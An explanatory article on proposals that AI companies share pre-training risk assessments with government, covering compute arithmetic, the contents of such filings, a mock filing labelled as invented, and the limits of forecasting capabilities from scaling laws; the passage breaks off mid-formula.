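# Sharing pre-training risk assessments with government before large AI training runs

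## Large training runs and the idea of assessing them first

A pre-training risk assessment is a document in which a company predicts, before training a planned artificial intelligence (AI) model, what the model will be able to do and what harm could result, and argues that the training run is safe enough to begin. A company can write one solely for its own managers, but under the proposal discussed here it would also give the document to a government before the run begins. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out that idea in October 2023, and several groups of researchers had suggested parts of it earlier that year.

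The proposal concerns large training runs, meaning those that use enough computation to produce a model at or near the level of the most capable yet built. Very few companies would therefore have to share risk assessments with government before training.

### How a company builds a model

Before building a large model, a company's researchers choose a design, collect data, reserve computers and train small experimental models to see which choices work. Then comes pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage of building the model. The model starts as a very large set of more or less random numbers, called parameters. Software feeds it text, computer code and other data as tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

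Over trillions of tokens, this simple exercise gives the model abilities that nobody programmed into it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, notes that pre-training can take several months and that companies commonly save a copy of the model partway through, called a checkpoint, to assess its progress. The final values of the parameters are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

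A pre-trained model continues text well but is a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it usable. They train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements in capability, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's international scientific review of AI.

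Next, the company's own staff usually start using the model, for instance to write code. This internal use can begin well before release, or even if the model is never released, and it carries its own risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, recommends that OpenAI evaluate those risks before a model spreads widely inside the company. The last stage is release, when the company gives customers access through a website or programming interface, or publishes the weights, which it can never take back.

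On this timeline, "before training" means after the company has settled its plan but before it starts pre-training. The company has a design, a compute budget and some results from smaller models, but no new model that could be tested or stolen. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers put safeguards in place during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one matters less. A pre-training assessment comes before all of these.

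### Measuring the size of a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single addition or multiplication. The total number of them measures the size of a training run, and a common rule of thumb gives that total for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × data tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing the model's guess takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations. The rule ignores some of the arithmetic, but it is close enough for planning.

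By this rule, a hypothetical run with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data would take 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only active parameters count, because many large models send each token through only part of the network, and the idle part adds almost no computation. On 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would last about 87 days.

The company picks both inputs in advance, so it can state the size of the run before spending any money, which is much of the appeal of FLOP to people who draft rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10^26 FLOP, purely as an illustration, as a threshold above which regulators could presume that a broadly capable model might be dangerous. The example run is three times that size. They like the measure because it is simple, objective and knowable beforehand. They concede that its main weakness is algorithmic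 progress, since the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year and a fixed threshold slowly loses its meaning. The formula also omits post-training, and that omission is growing.

### What a risk assessment is

Risk assessment is an old practice that uses a few basic terms. In a paint factory that stores solvent, the hazard, or the thing that can do harm, is flammable vapour. Likelihood is how probable a fire is, and severity is how bad it would be. Safeguards, such as ventilation and sprinklers, reduce one or the other. The residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The UK government's paper mentions one familiar test for this, whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable".

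The same terms apply to AI. A hazard might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or to break into computer networks. For severity, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) puts the scale of the worst cases at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards include removing certain material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests and guarding the weights against theft.

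Assessing the likelihood of harm requires a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model raises the risk of harm well above what it would be without the model. A model that explains how to make a weapon adds little risk if a library book explains it just as clearly.

The paint factory's managers can look up the temperature at which their solvent ignites, but a company about to start pre-training has to estimate the hazard itself.

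### What counts as a pre-training risk assessment

A pre-training risk assessment is a document about one planned model, written before its pre-training starts, that predicts the model's capabilities and risks and argues that the run is safe enough to begin. This definition excludes company-wide policies, which are not about one model, and test results from the finished model, which come too late. It also excludes a notice that gives only the start date and the number of chips, because it doesn't predict risk, and a list of concerns without a conclusion, because it doesn't argue that the run is safe enough. When the argument is fully structured and backed by evidence, the document amounts to a safety case, which operators write in aviation and nuclear power.

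A pre-training assessment applies a company's safety framework, its general policy on severe risks, to the next model it plans to train. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that such frameworks typically cover when to run tests, when to halt development, who is accountable and how the company will revise the policy. Most also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. People easily confuse the assessment with the framework, but a framework can stay the same while a company trains several models, whereas an assessment predicts whether one particular model will reach a threshold. The UK government's paper makes the same distinction between "model-agnostic" information about how a company handles risk and "model-specific" information about a particular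 system.

A system card describes a finished model, and the company usually publishes it at release along with test results. Governments now do some of this testing too. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI models, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine unreleased models. This pre-release testing happens after training, so testers can measure what could only be forecast before it. Their results can later show how accurate a pre-training assessment was.

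The third related document is the periodic risk report, in which a company reviews, every few months or every year, the current risks from models already in use. A chapter of such a report would still meet the definition if it made predictions about a training run that had not started and argued that the run was safe to start.

### Borderline runs

A strict reading of the definition excludes a very large new round of reinforcement learning on a base model that a company pre-trained last year, because no pre-training is about to start. But the resulting model may be far more capable than anything the original assessment described. This is the most serious of the three gaps discussed here, because so much progress now comes from post-training.

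There are proposals to close this gap. The UK government's paper suggests new assessments after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other substantial changes, such as giving a model access to tools. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 51 experts whether companies should treat significant updates to a deployed model like new models. Of these, 41 agreed and seven disagreed, which made it one of the five most disputed items on a list of 50. OpenAI has since moved considerably in this direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company says structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a post-training assessment, so a rule that mentioned only pre-training would not cover it. A rule meant to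 cover those runs has to include them explicitly.

Resuming training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, may require a new assessment. A workable test is whether the existing assessment still describes the model that the run will produce. If hardware fails in week six and engineers reload the copy from week five, the plan has not changed and the assessment still stands. But if the company takes a year-old checkpoint and trains it on 20 trillion new tokens, many of them from biology papers, it is again doing next-token prediction at scale, and no earlier document describes the model that will result. It seems sensible to conclude that the company owes a new assessment in that case.

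A company may extend a training run after assessing its risks. If the example run grows from 50 to 80 trillion tokens, compute rises from 3 × 10^26 to 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The original document was a proper pre-training assessment, but its predictions are for a smaller training run. The UK government's paper suggests that companies state the maximum compute they plan to use and report significant changes during training. A revision made during training cannot count as "before training", so a company that wants to avoid one could state a generous maximum at the start and base its predictions on that.

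### Where the idea came from

The parts of this idea appeared separately during 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test their earlier and smaller models, forecast how the planned model would turn out, and use the findings in a "training risk assessment". If the warning signs were serious enough, they said, the company should delay the run or train a weaker model. They also said that in a mature system, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run.

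Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists from 26 April to 8 May. Of the 51 respondents, 48 (94%) agreed that companies should assess risk before training powerful models, 40 of them strongly. Support was lower for registering large upcoming runs with a state body, with 40 respondents agreeing, 19 of them strongly. No survey question covered sending the risk assessment itself to a government, so the 94% figure is not evidence of support for that. The researchers invited people for their expertise in safety and governance, so the answers probably lean towards the views of people who already took the subject seriously.

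In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone came closer to the combined idea by proposing that companies voluntarily send "training run reports" to the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, ideally at least a month before training and again at later stages. The reports would cover test results and compute so that officials could anticipate new capabilities. Companies would not have to argue that their runs were safe.

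In July, Anderljung and colleagues used the term "pre-training risk assessments" but did not include such assessments in their minimum standards. They listed them among stricter practices, which they called nascent, that frontier models would probably warrant later. They also suggested requiring companies to reach certain safety and security milestones before starting training.

The UK government published its paper on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The paper says that before training, companies should share high-level details of the model with the relevant authorities and "justify why the training run does not impose unacceptable risk". It then lists seven kinds of information they could supply.

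Although the wording sounds like an instruction, the government wrote that the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and described it as a potential menu for a very small number of companies. Companies already followed some of the practices it listed. Academics and civil society groups were still discussing others, and the government warned that a few might prove infeasible or undesirable. The paper did not name an office to receive the justification. It referred only to "relevant government authorities" and acknowledged that these might still be under development.

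At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before training where appropriate. The details were still open when Belfield (2025) wrote *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, a short paper on whether each possible disclosure should go to the public or only to a trusted body such as the company's home government.

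## What a pre-training risk assessment contains

The UK government named seven kinds of information that a company could supply before training, and Belfield later named eight. Both lists include compute, data, expected capabilities and plans for testing. Belfield adds the dates of the run, measures to protect it from theft and sabotage, and more detail about the computing cluster and the people who will test the model. Only the UK government asks for an overall argument that the run is low-risk enough to go ahead, so a company could answer all eight of Belfield's points without justifying its plans.

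*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) specifies the document more fully, in a scheme that borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP would send a Training Authorization Application to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which would decide from that document alone whether training could begin.

| | UK government | Belfield | Salvador |
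|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Purpose, users, architecture and data; maximum compute, its location and supplier | Start and end dates; compute; data; the cluster's location, owner, energy source and capacity | Full specification of model and data; planned release channels; compute for each stage of training |
| Forecast | Predicted dangerous capabilities; evidence from small models | Expected capability level, and whether it will approach a threshold | Predicted test scores at several checkpoints, with ranges |
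| Safeguards | Efforts to reduce risk | Monitoring during training; physical, personnel and cyber security | Frequent checkpoint tests; safeguards with a margin; certified data centres |
| Testing | Plans for tests during and after training | Names of internal and external testers, their resources and their time | Tests during training; a plan for later tests follows once training is under way |
| Argument | Overall case that the run is low-risk enough; experts and affected groups consulted | None | No overall case, but evidence for each forecast |

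### The plan

The plan starts with what the company wants the model for. "A general-purpose assistant" is a poor answer because it fits nearly every large model. The UK government asks for intended uses and users, and Salvador also asks how the company will offer the model, for instance through a website or a programming interface. Neither question fully covers internal use, which a company can leave out by describing only the product. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic trains many exploratory models that it does not intend to release. Its staff use one of them, Model 2, heavily for coding and for agentic work, in which the model carries out long tasks on its own. An honest statement of purpose for such a model could name no customers, but it should describe what employees will let the model do.

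The architecture, or design of the network, helps a reader judge how far experience with earlier models carries over. Test results from last year's model are a fair guide to a larger version of it, but a worse guide to a model with a changed design. A reader can't tell which of these the company is training from a phrase like "an improved transformer" (the transformer is the standard design for language models). Salvador wants the full specification, with the proprietary parts marked, and would let the regulator examine even some runs below 10^26 FLOP if the design had new features.

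The description of the data gives early evidence of hazards. Belfield's example is biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, which could give a model abilities useful in both medicine and weapons. Belfield also asks what the company has done against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the training data. A vague description such as "publicly available and licensed data" covers neither point. A useful one would give the rough share of each kind of material and name the collections that the company deliberately left out. A company may be vague for reasons other than hiding a danger. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about data could expose copyrighted material and help people sue.

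The UK government asks for the maximum compute that the company plans to use. An answer of "more than 10^26 FLOP" would show whether a run crosses a legal threshold, but it would be equally true of the example run and one ten times as large. Salvador wants a precise figure and a timeline covering pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning. This breakdown also includes the post-training compute that the 6 × parameters × tokens rule leaves out.

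Only Belfield's and Salvador's lists include start and end dates, and Salvador's includes them as part of the training timeline. Testers who know when training will finish can keep staff free for the following weeks. The dates also give the length of the run, which anyone who knows the size of the cluster can use to estimate how much compute the company could use.

That makes the cluster's total capacity the most valuable part of Belfield's question about location. If a company names only "a major cloud provider", officials can't tell how much more it could train at the same site. With the owner's name, they know whom to ask about the run. The energy source mainly helps them estimate emissions, and a risk assessment would lose little without it. Belfield doubts the location will stay secret for long, since a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training frontier models and its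 power supply is often visible in satellite images.

### The forecast

In the forecast, the company says which dangerous abilities it expects and how close they will come to its capability thresholds. In Salvador's version, the company predicts the model's test scores at several checkpoints, gives a range for each score and explains how it arrived at the numbers. Such a forecast is much easier to prove wrong than "more capable than our current model", which is true of almost any large new run. At each checkpoint, engineers would fine-tune the saved copy before testing it, because otherwise it would look less capable than it is.

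Salvador argues that companies would have good reason to forecast accurately. A forecast that was too high would make them pay for safeguards they did not need, and one that was too low would risk a pause in training or closer scrutiny. This incentive works only if the predicted ranges are narrow enough for results to fall outside them. A company that predicted a score between 10% and 90% would face neither penalty. Salvador would accept wide ranges for very novel models but expects the company to tighten them as training goes on.

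The UK government also asks for evidence from small models that the full run does not pose unacceptably high risks. A company would typically train several models of increasing size, test each one for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, and extend the trend to the full-size model. A weak filing would include only how well the small models predict text, which is the easiest thing to measure but doesn't show how quickly the dangerous ability is improving.

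A forecast that the model will stay below a threshold is less informative if the threshold is vague. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition specifies the kind of user and the baseline, though people could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful". Many thresholds are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and eight earned 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. The UK government suggests defining thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has reached them. It concedes that testing is too immature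 to make this possible for every risk.

### The safeguards

The assessment should cover security because someone could steal a checkpoint before training ends. Belfield wants it to include the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures around the run, and points to a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, for how well a company protects its model weights. To reach the highest level, companies would have to restrict access to hardware and software and vet more staff, and Belfield thinks some would need help. Salvador would rate data centres by the strongest attacker they could keep out. The requirements would also cover anywhere else the company stored the model, and the credentials employees use to access it.

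Such descriptions vary widely in companies' existing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon described its security over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which is too vague for an outsider to check.

The assessment should describe data filtering, which removes hazardous material before the model can learn from it, in similar detail, including what the filter looks for and how much it misses. Even a good filter may not be enough, because a model might piece the same knowledge together from harmless documents. A company that relies on filtering should show that it makes small models worse at the dangerous tasks.

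Filtering can fail without anyone noticing, and forecasts can be wrong, so Belfield also asks how the company will watch for surprises during training. Salvador describes a schedule of small tests very often, medium-sized ones often and the full set at regular intervals. "Continuous monitoring" may mean very little, though it sounds stricter, because engineers always watch how well a model predicts text. That shows whether training is working but not whether the model has learned to write malware.

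The company then has to say what result would make it stop training. The UK government suggests preparing to pause a run if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready, and setting lower warning thresholds so that the model is less likely to pass the serious ones between tests. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 company frameworks as of December 2025, but many of them were soft. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting, and quote xAI's promise that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A firm condition would specify which test score triggers a halt, who must stop the run and how quickly, and what has to change before training resumes. It is much easier to agree on these terms before training than during a run, when a pause could leave 100,000 chips idle.

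### The testing plan

Belfield wants the company to name the internal teams and outside bodies that will test the model, and to state what resources and support they will get and how many weeks they will have. A promise that "external experts will red-team the model before release" (attack it to find its weaknesses) leaves out almost all of this. A company could keep that promise by giving two consultants a few days with the model. With names and dates on file before training, anyone can check later whether the testers got what the company promised.

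Outside evaluators' access to the model matters as much as the time they have to test it. The UK government recommends giving them a version without safety training, to see what a user who defeats the safeguards might get from it. They should also be able to fine-tune the model, as someone who stole the weights could.

The choice of tests also affects how strong the evidence is. Belfield gives the example of a promise to run uplift studies, which competitors might try to match. In an uplift study, researchers give only some participants access to the model, then compare how well the two groups do at a task. This costs more and takes longer than an automated test but produces better evidence. A company that hasn't planned an uplift study before training may not have time to run one before release.

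Stelling and colleagues also found that none of the 12 companies had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A testing plan could close this gap by specifying what the evaluators may publish, who can hold it back, and for what reasons.

### The argument for starting

Finally, the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It only needs to defend the decision to start training, not to release the model. Before release, harm could come only from theft of the model, from misuse or accidents inside the company, or from the model's own actions during tests and internal use. A promise to test thoroughly before release is a poor argument because it addresses none of these risks.

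For most companies, citing their own safety framework would not be enough to show that a run is safe, because the frameworks largely lack that argument. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had justified in advance the claim that its thresholds and safeguards would keep residual risk within the limits it had set. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50%, because it explained what an attacker could do with a stolen model at each level.

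The limits are also incomplete. As Stelling and colleagues note, OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It did not say what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable, and no other company combined severity with probability either. A reader of a pre-training assessment would therefore often have to trust that a risk is "acceptable" without knowing how the company defines the word.

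Some companies compare their risk with that of their competitors. This has some merit, since one more model adds less danger if several others can already do the same things. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could also let the whole industry lower its standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still allows them, but the company must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve. A pre-training assessment could adopt the same conditions.

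The UK government's list also includes any experts and affected groups who contributed to the project's design or risk assessment. Their names add little unless the company says what they examined and whether any objected.

A lighter format for the assessment would be a "pre-systems card", which is a system card drafted before training with forecasts in place of test results. Once the model existed, readcould compare this draft line by line with the final card. Because a system card describes a model, the company would still have to add its argument for starting the run.

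### A mock filing

The example run, with 1 trillion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, might produce the following short filing. All the details are invented.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A coding agent and general assistant. Staff will use it for AI research two weeks after post-training; customers will get access later. |
| Model and data | 1 trillion active parameters, same architecture as the previous model. 50 trillion tokens, with no biological sequence data. |
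| Compute | At most 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10^25 for post-training. |
| Dates and place | Pre-training takes 43 days from 1 March, on a cluster of 100,000 chips that the company owns. |
| Forecast | On 200 computer-intrusion tasks, the model will solve 35–50% after 25 trillion tokens and 50–65% after 50 trillion. The company's threshold is 75%. |
| Safeguards | Security that already suits a model at the 75% threshold. Tests every 5 trillion tokens, or about every four days. A score above 65% stops the run. |
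| Testing | Two named outside groups, with six weeks each and access to a version that does not refuse requests. |
| Argument | Even at the top of the forecast, the model stays ten points below the threshold. If it improves faster, the tests should reveal this in time. The main remaining risk is a dangerous skill that the 200 tasks do not measure. |

The first check is whether the compute matches the model's size and training data. It does, because the usual rule gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens.

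Next come the dates. Suppose each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 40% of that in practice, a share known as utilisation:

100,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

3 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days

The dates match too. (With chips half as fast, the run would take about 87 days.)

If the company had written 100 days instead of 43 and left everything else the same, the cluster would have time to perform about 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the amount in the filing. A reader should ask what the other 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP is for, since the declared post-training accounts for less than a sixth of it.

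The company may have an innocent reason for the extra capacity, such as allowing time for hardware failures or running other experiments on the same chips. It may also expect low utilisation, but the chips would have to work at only about 17% of their peak speed for the declared run to take 100 days. More worryingly, the company may be planning a larger model or a longer run. With the same number of parameters, the full 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for about 115 trillion tokens, and the forecast in the filing would be for a much smaller training run than the real one. The company's records of past utilisation and its inventory of training data should help settle the question.

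Belfield recommends this kind of cross-check between duration, compute, data and expected capability. If the four are consistent, others can have more confidence in each of them, and if they aren't, officials can ask why. The method is good at catching carelessness and clumsy concealment. But a company that wanted to deceive a government could adjust the numbers until they were consistent, so officials would also need evidence from outside the filing. They also can't use arithmetic to test the most important claim, that a model of this size will solve no more than 65% of the intrusion tasks.

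### What companies' own policies require before training

The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The stricter rules also apply once a model exists. For example, OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its "Critical" level, and Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. A company could comply with either rule and still begin a very large run without a written forecast.

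Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that companies would have to add much to these frameworks to turn them into good filings. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so some of the missing material already exists in the industry. The researchers scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

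Anthropic has completely rewritten its policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If it finds that it is using such a model internally between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant development decisions based on risk assessments, and those decisions could include whether to start a run. But the rules on Risk Reports do not require Anthropic to assess each run before training begins.

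Anthropic had trouble following its earlier policy, which was more forward-looking. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the policy mentioned a safety buffer for sixfold scaling, so that tests on one model would leave a margin for a larger one. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal at the time but wrote that it might need quantitative predictions later.

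Companies are not alone in emphasizing later stages. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures, including risk assessments based on forecasts before training and risk assessments before deployment. The paper's list of eight priorities includes the pre-deployment assessments but not the pre-training ones. Depending on the kind of risk, 70–86% of respondents agreed that pre-deployment assessments would reduce it. The experts did not see pre-training assessments as impractical, since at least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, puts risk assessment requirements first among five principles for AI legislation, but he says the company has long advocated risk assessment for commercially released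 models.

Companies are moving their risk assessments somewhat earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review a model goes through before internal deployment, and notes on unreleased models. Both come earlier than a system card, but still after the model exists.

Reports on finished models can also supply evidence for the next pre-training assessment. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 risk report on its Mythos Preview model that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during development. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for much more capable ones. A company could list such errors in its next assessment, along with what it has changed since. A government trying to judge whether the planned safeguards will work would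 probably find this more useful than another description of how they are supposed to work.

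## Estimating the risk of a model that does not exist yet

The mock filing predicts that the example run will produce a model able to solve 50–65% of a set of computer-intrusion tasks. Nobody can test that model yet, so the company has to estimate its score, and the harm that might result, from the training plan and the models it already has. This takes four steps, and an error in one carries over into the next.

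| Step | How a company makes the estimate | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| From compute and data to loss | Fits a curve to its own smaller models | High, if the training method stays the same |
| From loss to test scores | Extends the scores of smaller models | Good for some tests, poor for others |
| From test scores to dangerous abilities | Judges whether the tests resemble the real task | Doubtful |
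| From dangerous abilities to harm | Imagines who could misuse or lose control of the model, and how | Mostly guesswork |

The evidence is weakest for the last two steps, which are the ones a government cares about most.

### From compute and data to loss

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

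A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then used their results to design a larger model called Chinchilla, and people usually call the formula by that name:

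L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. The 2022 values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Suppose the company's previous model had 300 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives these results:

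| | Predecessor | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 3 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Tokens (D) | 1.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Compute (6ND) | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/N^a | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| B/D^b | 0.084 | 0.060 |
| Predicted loss | 1.825 | 1.784 |

Compute rises about 11 times, while the predicted loss falls by 0.041, or just over 2%.

The 2022 values are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best fit too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded the exponents too much. With the revised values (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658), the formula predicts losses of 1.898 for the predecessor and 1.870 for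 the example run. For the example run, the two versions differ by 0.086, twice the improvement that the 2022 version predicts from 11 times as much compute.

The original work's main practical lesson, that the most efficient ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still arrives at about that ratio. The example run uses 50 tokens per parameter, as a company might if it wanted a smaller model that was cheaper to operate.

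No company should forecast a real run with either set of values. The example run has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest model behind the formula and 100 times as many tokens, and its data would be different too. A company would instead train a series of small models with its own method and data, and fit a new curve to their results.

Extrapolating from smaller models can work very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. This is one success that a company chose to publish, but its competitors seem to trust the method too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*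 (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

### Why a small drop in loss says so little

In the 2022 version of the formula, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises only from 16.1% to 16.8%. Most of the loss is the part that no model can remove, but the rest falls by about 30%, from 0.135 to 0.094.

Loss is also an average over a huge number of tokens, very few of which depend on being able to spot a flaw in software. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and the new model gives those tokens a probability of 90% where the old one gave them 1%. This would be an enormous gain in ability, but it would reduce average loss by only 0.0045, about a ninth of the predicted drop of 0.041. The predicted drop could therefore include several such gains or none.

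At OpenAI, a modest drop in loss accompanied a large change in capabilities. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This drop in loss means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measures loss on its private code, so these numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. The later models also had far more post-training, so the drop in loss can't explain all of the improvement.

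Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the best single guide to progress. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that a model gains in pre-training, and he wants companies to base shared safety standards on loss. Even if he is right, loss is a guide to general capability, while pre-training assessors have to predict whether the model will be able to do particular dangerous things.

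### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also tried to predict a more concrete measure, GPT-4's score on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. They fitted a curve for each group, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training finished, using only information from before it started. It planned to register forecasts for various abilities before future large runs began, and hoped other companies would do the same.

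The 15 missing problems matter more for safety than the accurate predictions. The method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no curve to extend. A dangerous task may well be one that no earlier model could do at all.

GPT-4 also reversed a downward trend. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 did much better than any of them, so a forecaster who extended the curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

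*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes an earlier dispute over sudden jumps in ability. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that models below a certain size did no better than chance on some tasks, with no trend to suggest that larger models would succeed. Abilities that appeared only in the larger models came to be called emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

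A model's score can rise sharply even when its underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, it will complete about 0.1% of tasks. At 80% per step it will complete 11%, and at 95% it will complete 60%.

Measuring the individual steps would have given a forecaster plenty of warning. The jump still matters for misuse, because an attacker who needs all ten steps to work goes from almost certain failure to probable success. Changing the scoring doesn't always remove the jump. Lourie and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent".

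**How often prediction works.** Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, rose and then fell, steadily worsened or showed no trend. Small choices in the set-up could completely change the trend. For example, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models on one test. A common-sense test had an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another.

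A few months later, researchers at Apple reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted test accuracy directly from compute, because errors build up when a forecaster predicts loss first and then converts it into a score. Their formula is

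−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

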